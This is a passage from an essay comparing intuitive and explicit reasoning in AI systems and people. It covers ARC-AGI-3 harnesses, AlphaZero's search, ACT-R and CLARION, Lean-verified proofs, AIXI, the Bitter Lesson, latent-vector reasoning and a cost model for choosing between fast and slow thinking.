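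The newest edition, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games with no stated rules or goal. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier play, and plan moves inside it. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games using this method and 13.33% without it. This gain is much larger than any on the grid puzzles. Part of it comes from replaying games that scored below 80 on a first run and keeping the better result, but that can't explain an 80-point gain.

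Even so, writing the rules down as a program may not be the only way to succeed. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one that lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The weaker setups may have scored lower because they lacked a memory that lasts through a game, which both a program file and a saved chain of thought provide.

### Search and a network that train each other

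On the grid puzzles, the two methods work separately and their results are combined at the end. In AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, each method trains the other. The program learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

AlphaZero has a neural network that looks at a position and gives two things, a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. This is the intuitive part, since the answer comes in one pass without stated steps. The other part is a search, which tries out lines of play one at a time, as in "this move, then that reply". To decide which move to explore next, it gives every move *m* a score,

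$$Q(m) + k \, P(m) \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(m)},$$

where *Q* is the average result found so far after that move (from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win), *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often it has tried all the moves together, and *k* is a constant.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1, and *k* is 1.5. After nine tries, all on A with an average result of 0.1, A's score is 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.37. The search has not tried B yet, so B's *Q* is 0 and its score is 1.5 × 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.45. The search therefore tries B next. If B turns out well, its *Q* rises and the search keeps returning to it. Otherwise, the search goes back to A after one try on B.

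In training, AlphaZero makes 800 such tries before each move. Suppose 600 of them end up on B and 150 on A. The program then adjusts the network's weights so that, in positions like this, its first guess moves towards 0.75 for B and 0.19 for A. It also adjusts the estimate of the winner towards the game's actual result. The next search starts from a better first guess, so it wastes fewer tries and searches further ahead, which gives the network better results to learn from.

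Elo ratings show how much search and the network each contribute. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three points out of four. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) reported ratings for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came just before AlphaZero. It reached 5,185 with search, and its network alone reached 3,055. Crazy Stone, a strong older program that searched with only simple learned patterns to guide it, was rated about 1,900 in DeepMind's earlier tests. The network and search together are therefore rated more than 2,000 points above the network alone, which is the stronger of the two parts. The Elo formula predicts that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the combination. The ceiling that applied to ARC doesn't apply here, because the search uses the network thousands of times on positions it would otherwise never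 have evaluated, rather than choosing between two finished answers.

Later chess networks play much better without search than earlier ones did. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) trained a network of 270 million weights on about 15 billion moves, each labeled with an estimate of its chance of winning. The network plays the legal move it scores highest. The researchers measured its playing strength in a tournament with versions of AlphaZero.

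| Player | Search while playing | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, network's favourite move | no | 1,620 |
| AlphaZero, move leading to the position its network likes best | no | 1,853 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | no | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero, 400 tries per move | yes | 2,502 |

The new network earned a rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, about the level of a grandmaster. It beat AlphaZero's network alone by a wide margin, but AlphaZero with search outscored it by about three points to one. In 2024 Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers, who worked with the open chess project Leela Chess Zero, reported another network that matched the new network's strength with about a thirtieth of the computation.

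These networks show that a program can play very well without searching at the board, but not that intuition can do without search altogether. The 15 billion estimates came from Stockfish, a chess program that searches, so the network had learned from the results of explicit search. Search was also used at the end of games. When the network gave all its best moves at least a 99% chance of winning, it would switch between winning plans without finishing. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm that the position was won and play out the rest.

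Symbolic programs have also adopted neural networks. Stockfish's programmers relied for years on handwritten rules to judge chess positions, then added a small neural network for this in 2020. Neural networks and search-based engines miss different things. Monroe and Chalmers found that their network could recognise fortresses, positions in which the weaker side cannot lose because the stronger side cannot break through. Search-based engines struggle with these because they can look many moves ahead and still find an advantage that never leads to a win.

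### Rules that become habits, and habits that yield rules

AlphaZero's training resembles the way people acquire skills according to ACT-R, a theory that the psychologist John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University has developed since the 1970s. In this theory, people have two stores of knowledge. One holds facts, which they can state. The other holds rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that", which they can't inspect or report. A beginner learns facts from a teacher and uses general rules to apply them, which is slow because the beginner has to recall each fact first.

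Someone learning the piano, for example, sees a note on the second line of the treble staff. In the ACT-R theory, one rule prompts them to recall which key that is, they remember that it is G, and another rule has them press it. With enough repetition, these steps merge into a single rule: for a note on the second line, press G. The theory assumes each rule takes about 50 milliseconds, so if recalling the fact takes 300, the old sequence takes 400 milliseconds and the new rule takes 50. The new rule skips the step at which the player could have said "that's a G", which would explain why skilled people often can't say what they are doing. It may also be why a pianist who goes back to thinking about single notes slows down.

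The new rule doesn't take over at once. Each rule has a strength, and the rule with the most strength usually wins, with some random variation. Whenever the old sequence runs, the new rule forms again and its strength *U* moves part of the way towards that of the old rule:

$$U_{\text{new}} \leftarrow U_{\text{new}} + 0.2 \, (U_{\text{old}} - U_{\text{new}}).$$

If the old rule has a strength of 10 and the new one starts at 0, the new one reaches 2 after one repetition, 6.7 after five and 8.9 after ten. By then ACT-R sometimes chooses the new rule by chance. Once it does, the new rule benefits from being faster, because ACT-R subtracts the time taken from the reward. So a person acquires the habit only through repetition, not by being told the rule.

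One prediction is that a habit, unlike a fact, should work in only one direction. In 1994 Anderson and Jon Fincham had people memorise example sports schedules, in which the second session of the week might always come two days after the first and an hour earlier in the day. People who had practised working out the second time from the first became faster at that than at the reverse. If they had been recalling a fact, the direction should have made little difference.

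A rival explanation is that practice builds up a store of remembered answers. Gordon Logan had people do sums with letters, such as deciding whether A + 2 = C. At first they counted through the alphabet, taking about half a second for each extra letter. After a dozen or so sessions, the size of the number made almost no difference, so they were no longer counting. But they went back to counting with letters they hadn't practised. They had learned particular sums, much as chess masters store particular patterns. This is evidence against the idea that people get faster at the rule in general. It is weaker evidence against ACT-R than it first appears, because the merged rules in that theory are also specific, like the pianist's new rule, which applies only to the second line.

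ACT-R's habits are also still rules made of symbols, even though the person can't state them. They therefore have some features that people associate with intuition and others they associate with reasoning, as understanding a sentence does.

Anderson's account suits skills that people learn from instructions. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun thought that people learn many other skills in the reverse order, becoming competent first and working out what they are doing later. With Edward Merrill and Todd Peterson, he described a model called CLARION in 2001. Its lower level is a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions succeed in which situations. Its upper level is a list of explicit rules. Whenever an action chosen by the lower level succeeds and no rule covers it, the model adds one, then widens or narrows that rule depending on how well it works.

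Sun and colleagues tested their model, CLARION, on steering a simulated submarine through a minefield with sonar. For example, the rule "if there is a mine close by on the left, turn right" might have worked eight times out of ten, while the wider rule "if there is a mine on the left at any distance, turn right" would have worked 15 times out of 18. CLARION scores each rule with a formula that gives less credit to small samples, (successes + 1)/(tries + 2). The narrow rule scores 0.75 and the wide one 0.80, so the model widens the rule. CLARION learned faster using its rules and its network together than using the network alone, and both people and the model did worse when a second, attention-demanding task was added. Researchers can adjust many settings in the model to fit human data, so its match with people is weaker evidence than its faster learning.

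There is independent evidence that people often gain a skill before they can explain it. William Stanley and colleagues (1989) had people learn to control a simulated sugar factory and occasionally explain to an unseen partner how to do it. The learners' results improved well before their explanations were good enough to help the partners. The nurses who could sense infections in newborns also had the skill before anyone listed the signs they used. For new nurses, that list is the kind of explicit knowledge that ACT-R starts from, so the two theories describe different halves of one cycle.

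Some language models now go through part of this cycle. Nguyen and Trinh had a reasoning model write out its reasoning on many ARC puzzles, kept the 1,036 cases that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on them. This turned explicit steps into weights, as AlphaZero's search does when it trains its network. The training helped less than better use of the available time did. Like AlphaZero and the compiled habits of ACT-R, this method needs something outside the learner to distinguish good steps from bad ones, such as the result of a game or the known answer to a puzzle.

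### Models that propose proofs and a program that checks them

Mathematics has an unusually good test of this kind in Lean, a program introduced in 2013 that checks proofs. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this removes a bottleneck, because no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on and must otherwise take some on trust.

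AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, uses Lean the way AlphaZero uses the rules of chess. A network proposes the next step of a proof, a search explores many steps, and Lean accepts or rejects them. The network then trains on the proofs that pass. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the program solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, but it took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours. People first had to translate the problems into Lean.

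By 2026 the scale was much larger. The programmer Simon Willison reported that in August OpenAI published proofs, with Lean versions, of ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. In October OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, which TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts as 372 groups of results. In November *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explained how to interpret them. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them included Lean code.

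More than half of the papers had no code, so the model evidently doesn't need Lean to find proofs. Lean makes it possible to tell which proofs are right. If one paper in a hundred contained a mistake, about seven of the 722 would be bad, and someone without a checker would have to read them all to find out which. Lean also catches slips that a tired reader misses, such as a sign error. So the model and Lean are complementary if the goal is theorems that other people can safely build on, even if together they prove no more theorems than the model would alone.

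On ARC, a program could fit all the examples and still be wrong. Lean's check is far stronger because it covers every step of a proof, but it has a similar gap. It shows that the proof establishes the statement in the code, and somebody still has to check that this is the statement in the paper. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so if the code allows any natural numbers, a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, but if a slip made a theorem weaker than intended, Lean would accept a proof of it.

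Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that had code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't said it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code covers only an intermediate result. For the other theorems, a mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell whether the code's statement matches the paper's by reading a few lines.

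Some theorems can't be stated in a few lines. Axiom, an AI company, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof took up thousands of pages. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports no known careful check of the hardest ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. The theorem gives a list that is supposed to contain every finite simple group, so if the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the real group would be missing and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. Most theorems aren't so sensitive to errors in their definitions.

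Checking a formal proof can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores.

As proofs become easier to produce, the work that remains for people is mostly choosing definitions and judging whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped build Lean's main library, welcome the idea of putting all of mathematics into Lean. But they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible, and think a careless effort would probably do lasting damage. Lean rejects wrong steps but can accept a poorly chosen definition, and thousands of later proofs may then depend on it.

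## The case for a single best mode

Someone who believes in a single best mode can accept that language models and proof checkers currently work best together, and still think that one of them will become unnecessary. Arguments for this view come from the theory of computation, mathematical work on ideal agents and the history of AI, but they don't all favour the same mode.

### Any computer can imitate any other

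In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can carry out any computation, given a suitable program. Computer scientists call such machines universal. Any universal machine can imitate any other, because it only needs a program that describes the other machine. This suggests an argument for explicit reasoning:

1. Thinking is a kind of computation.
2. A universal machine can carry out any computation.
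3. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited patience is a universal machine, because they can follow any program by hand.
4. So explicit reasoning can do anything that intuition can, and nobody needs a second mode.

Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a language model can take the person's place by writing out its steps. Intuition has a weaker claim to universality. A neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired, but it may need an astronomical number of units.

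Some philosophers reject the premise that thinking is computation, but even if it's true, the argument leaves out the time that imitation takes. DeepMind's chess network that plays without search has 270 million weights, so choosing a move takes at least about 270 million multiplications. A person doing one every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 85 years per move. Computers imitate each other much faster than that, but any slowdown matters when there is a deadline. If a computer runs a thousand times slower when imitating a rival than the rival itself runs, it needs two hours to do what the rival does in about seven seconds.

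It's also doubtful that the person with the pencil is reasoning explicitly about chess, since after 85 years they could explain the move no better than the network could. Because the argument works equally well for every universal machine, it doesn't show that any one of them is best.

### An ideal agent

A different argument starts from the definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, two 50-cent coins are tossed each round, and the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head.

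They score an agent $\pi$ by adding up how well it does in every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because intelligent people expect simple explanations to hold. For example, they continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess.

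One agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives each the weight $2^{-K}$, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. So if the formula measures intelligence, there seems to be one best way of being intelligent.

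But AIXI isn't a mode of intelligence, because the formula scores only what an agent does. Legg and Hutter stress that it places no limits on how the agent works inside. A gigantic table listing AIXI's action for every possible history would score just as high as AIXI, even though AIXI's definition, which compares programs and considers every possible future, sounds like an extreme form of explicit reasoning. The formula therefore can't be used to rank the ways an agent might arrive at its behaviour.

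Nobody can build AIXI either. No program can compute $K$ for every environment, and even if one could, the rest of the calculation would take far too long. Hutter describes AIXI as "limit-computable", which means that a program could make guesses that eventually settle on the answer, but there is no general way to determine when they have settled. Legg and Hutter reply to such objections that limits on resources don't belong in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain is smaller. That seems right about the word "intelligence", but someone choosing how to solve a problem is still limited by the time and computation each method needs. Legg and Hutter themselves call efficiency a key goal of AI.

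Even an agent with AIXI's unlimited resources would be best only on average. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets each note they say yes to. By the 13th note any sensible player says yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. A single best mode must be at least as good as its rivals on every task that matters, and if tasks like this one matter, no agent that learns from experience is guaranteed to meet that standard.

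The average depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because the language affects the length of the shortest program. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that can be enough to change which agent scores highest. Legg and Hutter knew this and expected the effect to be minor if the language was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without some such restriction, the effect can be as bad as possible.

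Their proof uses an imaginary world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but never rewards the agent again once it departs from that policy. In the coin game, the policy could be to guess two heads every time. By choosing the language, Leike and Hutter can make AIXI begin with a belief of about 99% that it is in this world. The expected reward for guessing one head is then at most about 0.01, whereas guessing two heads earns a reward a quarter of the time. AIXI therefore keeps guessing two heads forever, although one head comes up twice as often. Experience never corrects the belief, because the imaginary world and the ordinary one look the same to an agent that follows the policy.

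AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum by another measure if it uses the wrong language, while any policy a computer can carry out scores close to the maximum by some measure. Hutter had also argued that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every agent, including one that acts at random, so it is not a reason to prefer AIXI.

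*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration helps. An agent that sometimes tries actions it thinks are bad would soon discover that guessing one head is harmless. However, it would also try disastrous actions, as the example of the questioner with the gun shows. Leike and Hutter still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a chosen language.

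### The Bitter Lesson

Engineers more often appeal to history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods that rely on what people know about a problem. Building in that knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually the knowledge holds back further progress. Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if the amount of computation were fixed. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys twice as much at the end of a two-year project, which may not seem worth waiting for, but about a thousand times as much after 20 years.

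Rich Sutton's cases in "The Bitter Lesson" are chess, Go, speech and vision. In 1997, a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov at chess, while most computer chess researchers were trying to capture how people understand the game. Go programmers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search, but this proved useless or worse once others applied search on a large scale. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers gave up hand-designed edge detectors for neural networks.

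Sutton's essay supports both search and learning, the two methods he says keep improving with more computation, though people often cite it in favour of neural networks over symbols, and hence in favour of intuition. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. Search is the more explicit method, because the program generates possible moves, compares them and could print out every line it looked at. Sutton wants researchers to build in only methods for discovering things, not the things they have discovered. A network that develops its own marks for the letters in an ABA pattern, or writes its own programs for ARC puzzles, is using symbolic structure that nobody built in, which is consistent with his advice.

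The winning systems still contain some human-designed structure. Sutton says that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every place in a picture. People built this in because they knew that a cat in the corner looks like a cat in the middle. The old vision programs contained far more built-in knowledge, so this is a small exception, but it makes Sutton's lesson a matter of how much to build in.

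DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts this historical pattern but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to continue. In all of Sutton's cases, researchers could easily tell whether a program had succeeded and could get plenty of examples. A café owner with two weeks of customer records has neither advantage, and a faster computer won't provide more records. Sutton also grants that building in human knowledge works better in the short term, so his argument is about the long run. Someone who needs a working system by the end of the year may still do better by building in what they know.

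### Steps that a network absorbs

Supporters of intuition argue more convincingly that enough training makes explicit steps unnecessary. In people, practice turns slow steps into fast habits. If trained networks do the same, they will eventually solve by intuition every kind of problem that now needs written steps.

The clearest demonstration is in arithmetic. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber (2024) started with a small language model, GPT-2 Small, that wrote out its steps. They removed the steps a few at a time, training the model further after each cut, until it wrote only the answer. It could then multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while the same model trained on answers alone couldn't get past four digits. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so the model can't have memorised the products and must have learned a procedure that runs within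 one pass.

Evidence about ordinary language models comes from trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, wrote 150 new ones so that the models couldn't have seen the answers. A third were about prices, such as a potato and a camera that cost $1.40 together when the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Others were about machines that work at the same rate, or about something that doubles every day. The researchers also wrote 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. About 450 people answered a sample of the questions.

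| | Trick sums: correct | Trick sums: tempting wrong answer | False assumptions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (the version called davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| people | 38% | 55% | 26% |

ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually wrote out steps for the sums unprompted. When Hagendorff and colleagues told them to give the shortest possible answer and no reasoning, GPT-4 still got 88% right, and the change for ChatGPT-3.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. Older models relied more on written steps but were worse at using them. Telling GPT-3 to use algebra raised its score from 5% to 28%, and most of its wrong answers were not the errors the questions were designed to provoke.

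GPT-3 could also learn to answer correctly right away from solved examples placed before the question. Its score rose from 2% to 92% on the machine problems after two examples, from 12% to 92% on the doubling problems after seven, and from 0% to about 78% on the price problems after 30. On the machine and doubling problems, the model may have learned only shortcuts, because the answer to a machine problem is a number already in the question and the answer to a doubling problem is the total time minus one. A shortcut is less likely to explain the gain on questions with false assumptions, from 18% to over 64%, because those questions have little in common with each other.

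Recent work supports the suspicion about shortcuts. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave riddles to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without letting them think at length first. It concluded that the models "respond to how problems look, not what they require". Absorption is also unsteady. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on 200 versions of each trick question throughout training. OLMo3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, switched back and forth between the tempting answer and the right one, even late in training. The version with seven billion weights mostly stuck with the tempting answer on the bat-and-ball problem.

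Tests that switch a model's thinking on and off give a rough idea of how much current models can do without it:

- On the US law school admission test, five of the six strongest models in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) scored above 97%. Turning off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 cost them 3 to 8 points, mostly in logical reasoning.
- On factual questions, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 models with and without thinking. Thinking helped in 18 cases and added 2.3 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 11.0 to a gain of 17.3. It helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all on the hardest, probably because steps can help a model to retrieve a fact but can't supply one it never learned.
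- On sorting astronomical detections into five classes, *AstroAlertBench* (2026) found that thinking added 7 to 12 points for three very large models, made no clear difference to a medium-sized one and made the smallest much worse.

Models no longer need a thinking phase for most of the law test, although a fall from 97% to 92% would still mean more than twice as many mistakes. These figures may understate how much steps matter, because a model with thinking turned off can still write steps in its answer, as GPT-4 did on the trick sums. The astronomy result fits poorly with absorption, because the benefit of thinking grew as models grew. It should have shrunk if large networks absorbed steps faster than they learned to use them.

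Intuition can absorb explicit reasoning, but only when there are results of that reasoning to learn from. Deng's model learned to multiply in one pass from worked calculations, and DeepMind's chess network learned from the evaluations of a program that searches. If nobody has solved a problem, there are no solutions to train on, so somebody has to find one first. A network of fixed depth would also run out of layers on long enough problems. Because of absorption, though, a list of tasks that need explicit steps can go out of date quickly. The trick sums needed them with GPT-3 but mostly did not with GPT-4.

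### Whether words are the best medium

Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely" that human language, which today's chains of thought use, is the best medium for a universal computer. They expect machines to discover better ones by learning from experience. They argue in part that a machine trained to imitate human thinking also learns human errors. Such a machine might have explained a physical problem by spirits 5,000 years ago, by God 1,000 years ago, and by Newton's mechanics 300 years ago.

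The history of physics supports Silver and Sutton's view that thinkers need to test their ideas against the world. It is weaker evidence against human language, because people went from explaining nature by spirits to explaining it by quantum mechanics while still using human languages, with mathematics added. Silver and Sutton's claim that there are better modes of thought than human language also doesn't favor intuition, because the alternatives they list include symbolic computation as well as distributed and continuous kinds. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs and then produced a hundred million more. It writes its proofs in code that the proof checker Lean can verify, which is more explicit than English.

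A more radical alternative is to reason in the network's internal vectors, the lists of numbers it computes before choosing each token. Each token GPT-2 writes is one choice out of about 50,000, so it carries roughly 16 bits. The vector behind that choice has at least 768 numbers and could carry much more, including several possible continuations at once.

Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tested this in 2024 with a method called Coconut. They fed the vector back into the network as the next input instead of turning it into a word, and repeated this a few times before letting the model answer. They trained the model by starting with written steps and gradually replacing them with these vectors.

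| GPT-2 on two kinds of problem | No steps | Written steps | Vector steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| school maths problems in words | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| logic puzzles that require planning | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

In the logic puzzles, the model had to find a path through statements about made-up categories, with many dead ends. Written steps commit it to one path early, while a vector can keep several open. This supports Silver and Sutton, but a model trained by Deng's method, with no intermediate steps, did about as well on these puzzles. The puzzles may therefore have suited absorption, and the vectors may not have been essential. On the maths problems, vector steps worked better than no steps but worse than written ones. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so neither result is strong evidence about which medium is best for a large model.

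Reasoning in vectors also fits neither mode well. It proceeds step by step, as explicit reasoning does, but nobody can read the steps, and it isn't clear that they could be put into words. If it turned out to be best, that would not show that either intuition or explicit symbolic reasoning is the best mode.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

People who doubt that any mode could be best often cite a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns a search for a good answer among a finite set of candidates, each with one of a finite set of scores. A problem is a function $f$ that gives every candidate its score. A method $a$ tests candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the scores it has seen to decide what to test next. Let $d$ be the sequence of scores it has seen after $m$ tests. Then for any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any $d$ and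 $m$,

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible problem. Averaged over all problems with equal weight, then, every method does equally well, whatever measure of success people use, as long as it depends only on the scores.

Suppose there are three boxes, each of which either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible problems. A player may open two boxes and succeeds by finding at least one coin. Any method succeeds in six of the eight problems. A player who opens boxes 1 and 2 succeeds in three of the four problems where box 3 holds a coin, and in three of the four where it is empty. A player who opens boxes 1 and 3 succeeds in all four problems where box 3 holds a coin, but in only two of the four where it is empty.

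The theorem does rule out a mode that is better than another on some problem and never worse on any. But the single-best-mode claim is about tasks that matter, and the theorem counts every conceivable problem equally, though most of them have no pattern. If box 3 always holds a coin, opening box 3 first is better. Later work showed that the averages come out equal over a smaller set of problems only if swapping the scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. The problems with a coin in box 3 fail this condition, because moving the coin to box 1 gives a problem that never occurs. The problems people face fail it too, since nobody plays a version of chess in which the values of the positions have been shuffled at random.

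Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem in the same way, by giving simple environments more weight. They had to choose unequal weights anyway, because infinitely many environments cannot all be weighted equally. The theorem also doesn't support combining intuition with explicit reasoning, because a mixture is just another method and does no better over all possible problems than opening boxes at random.

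### Whether networks supply only the implicit half

Ron Sun, who described the CLARION model of skill learning with two colleagues, has a more specific reason for wanting two modes. In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, Sun (2024) argues that language models match the implicit half of the human mind, which includes intuition and instinct, and that explicit symbolic processes have to come from somewhere else. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had argued that computers couldn't have human intuition. Sun thinks they were right about the symbolic programs of the 1980s, but that language models have since shown that another kind of computation can capture intuition.

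To argue that language models resemble human intuition, Sun cites studies in which they share human quirks, such as a bias towards arguments with believable conclusions. In a test of predicting what a mistaken person will believe, a model was right 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. A model's judgements of how similar two colours are, made from their numerical codes, correlated with people's judgements at between 0.6 and 0.9. Sun finds that the models lack rigorous logic, controlled step-by-step thought, and the ability to recombine symbols systematically rather than occasionally. He therefore proposes putting a language model inside a larger design like CLARION, with explicit rules alongside it.

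Sun's claim that language models are missing something has held up less well than his claim about intuition. His evidence comes mostly from models of 2022 and 2023, and he cites a 2023 assessment that GPT-4 could do fast thinking but not slow thinking. In 2026 a language model wrote proofs for hundreds of mathematics problems, and proof is among the most rigorous and deliberate kinds of human thought. In written reasoning, language models have largely come to capture symbolic processes by themselves, though Sun calls the view that they will do so "somewhat simplistic". It is less clear whether they reason symbolically internally, since even the variable-like representations in Llama3-70B aren't fully abstract.

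Sun's argument is about what it takes to model the human mind. Even if people need two kinds of process, a machine might do better with one, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But a model that writes out a proof still uses explicit steps, whichever network produces them. Its success is therefore evidence against Sun's view that the steps have to come from a separate component, but it supports his view that a mind needs them.

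## The cost of thinking and the choice of mode

Explicit steps take longer than an immediate answer, whether they come from a separate component or from the same network. Someone who can do both has to choose between them each time. The best choice depends on the time and effort thinking takes as well as on accuracy, so having both modes can be worthwhile even if one is always more accurate.

Suppose that 80% of the calls to a help desk are about familiar faults and 20% are about new ones. A technician who says the first thing that comes to mind is right on 95% of the familiar calls and 30% of the new ones. Thinking slowly raises these rates to 97% and 85%. A right answer is worth 1, and slow thinking subtracts 0.10 each time.

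| Kind of call | Share of calls | Fast answer | Slow answer before the cost | Slow answer after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | 80% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| new | 20% | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Always answering fast is worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82 per call. Always thinking slowly is worth 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.846. A technician who could always tell the two kinds of call apart, and thought slowly only about the new ones, would get 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. Using both modes this way is better than always thinking slowly, even though slow thinking is more accurate on both kinds of call.

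Real technicians sometimes mistake a familiar fault for a new one, or a new one for a familiar one. Thinking slowly about a familiar fault loses 0.08, and answering fast about a new one loses 0.45. If the technician misjudges each kind with probability *e*, the average loss is (0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.45)*e*, so each call is worth 0.91 − 0.154*e*. This beats always thinking slowly only while *e* is below about 42%, which is not much better than the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

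Rushing a new fault is over five times as bad as thinking slowly about a familiar one, so the technician should think slowly whenever the chance that a fault is new exceeds about 15%. A technician who thinks slowly about every new fault and half the familiar ones chooses the wrong mode on 40% of all calls but still gets 0.878.

Mixing the modes doesn't help if the technician has no idea which one suits the call. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) proposes an economic model in which a person decides by deliberation with a fixed probability and by intuition otherwise. The model fits some data on people's choices better than several standard models. But a technician who thought slowly about a random half of the calls would get 0.833, halfway between the two pure policies.

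The best mode also depends on the penalty for slow thinking. If the penalty were below 0.02, slow thinking would be best on every call, because it gains 0.02 in accuracy even on familiar faults. If it were above 0.55, fast answers would always be best. As computation gets cheaper, the penalty should fall below the lower threshold for more tasks, and an AI system may as well think slowly about every case in them. However, this holds only if slow thinking is at least as accurate as fast answers on familiar cases. Where it reduces accuracy, as when people describe a face before trying to recognise it, slow thinking would be a mistake even with no penalty.

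### Why two modes and not 93

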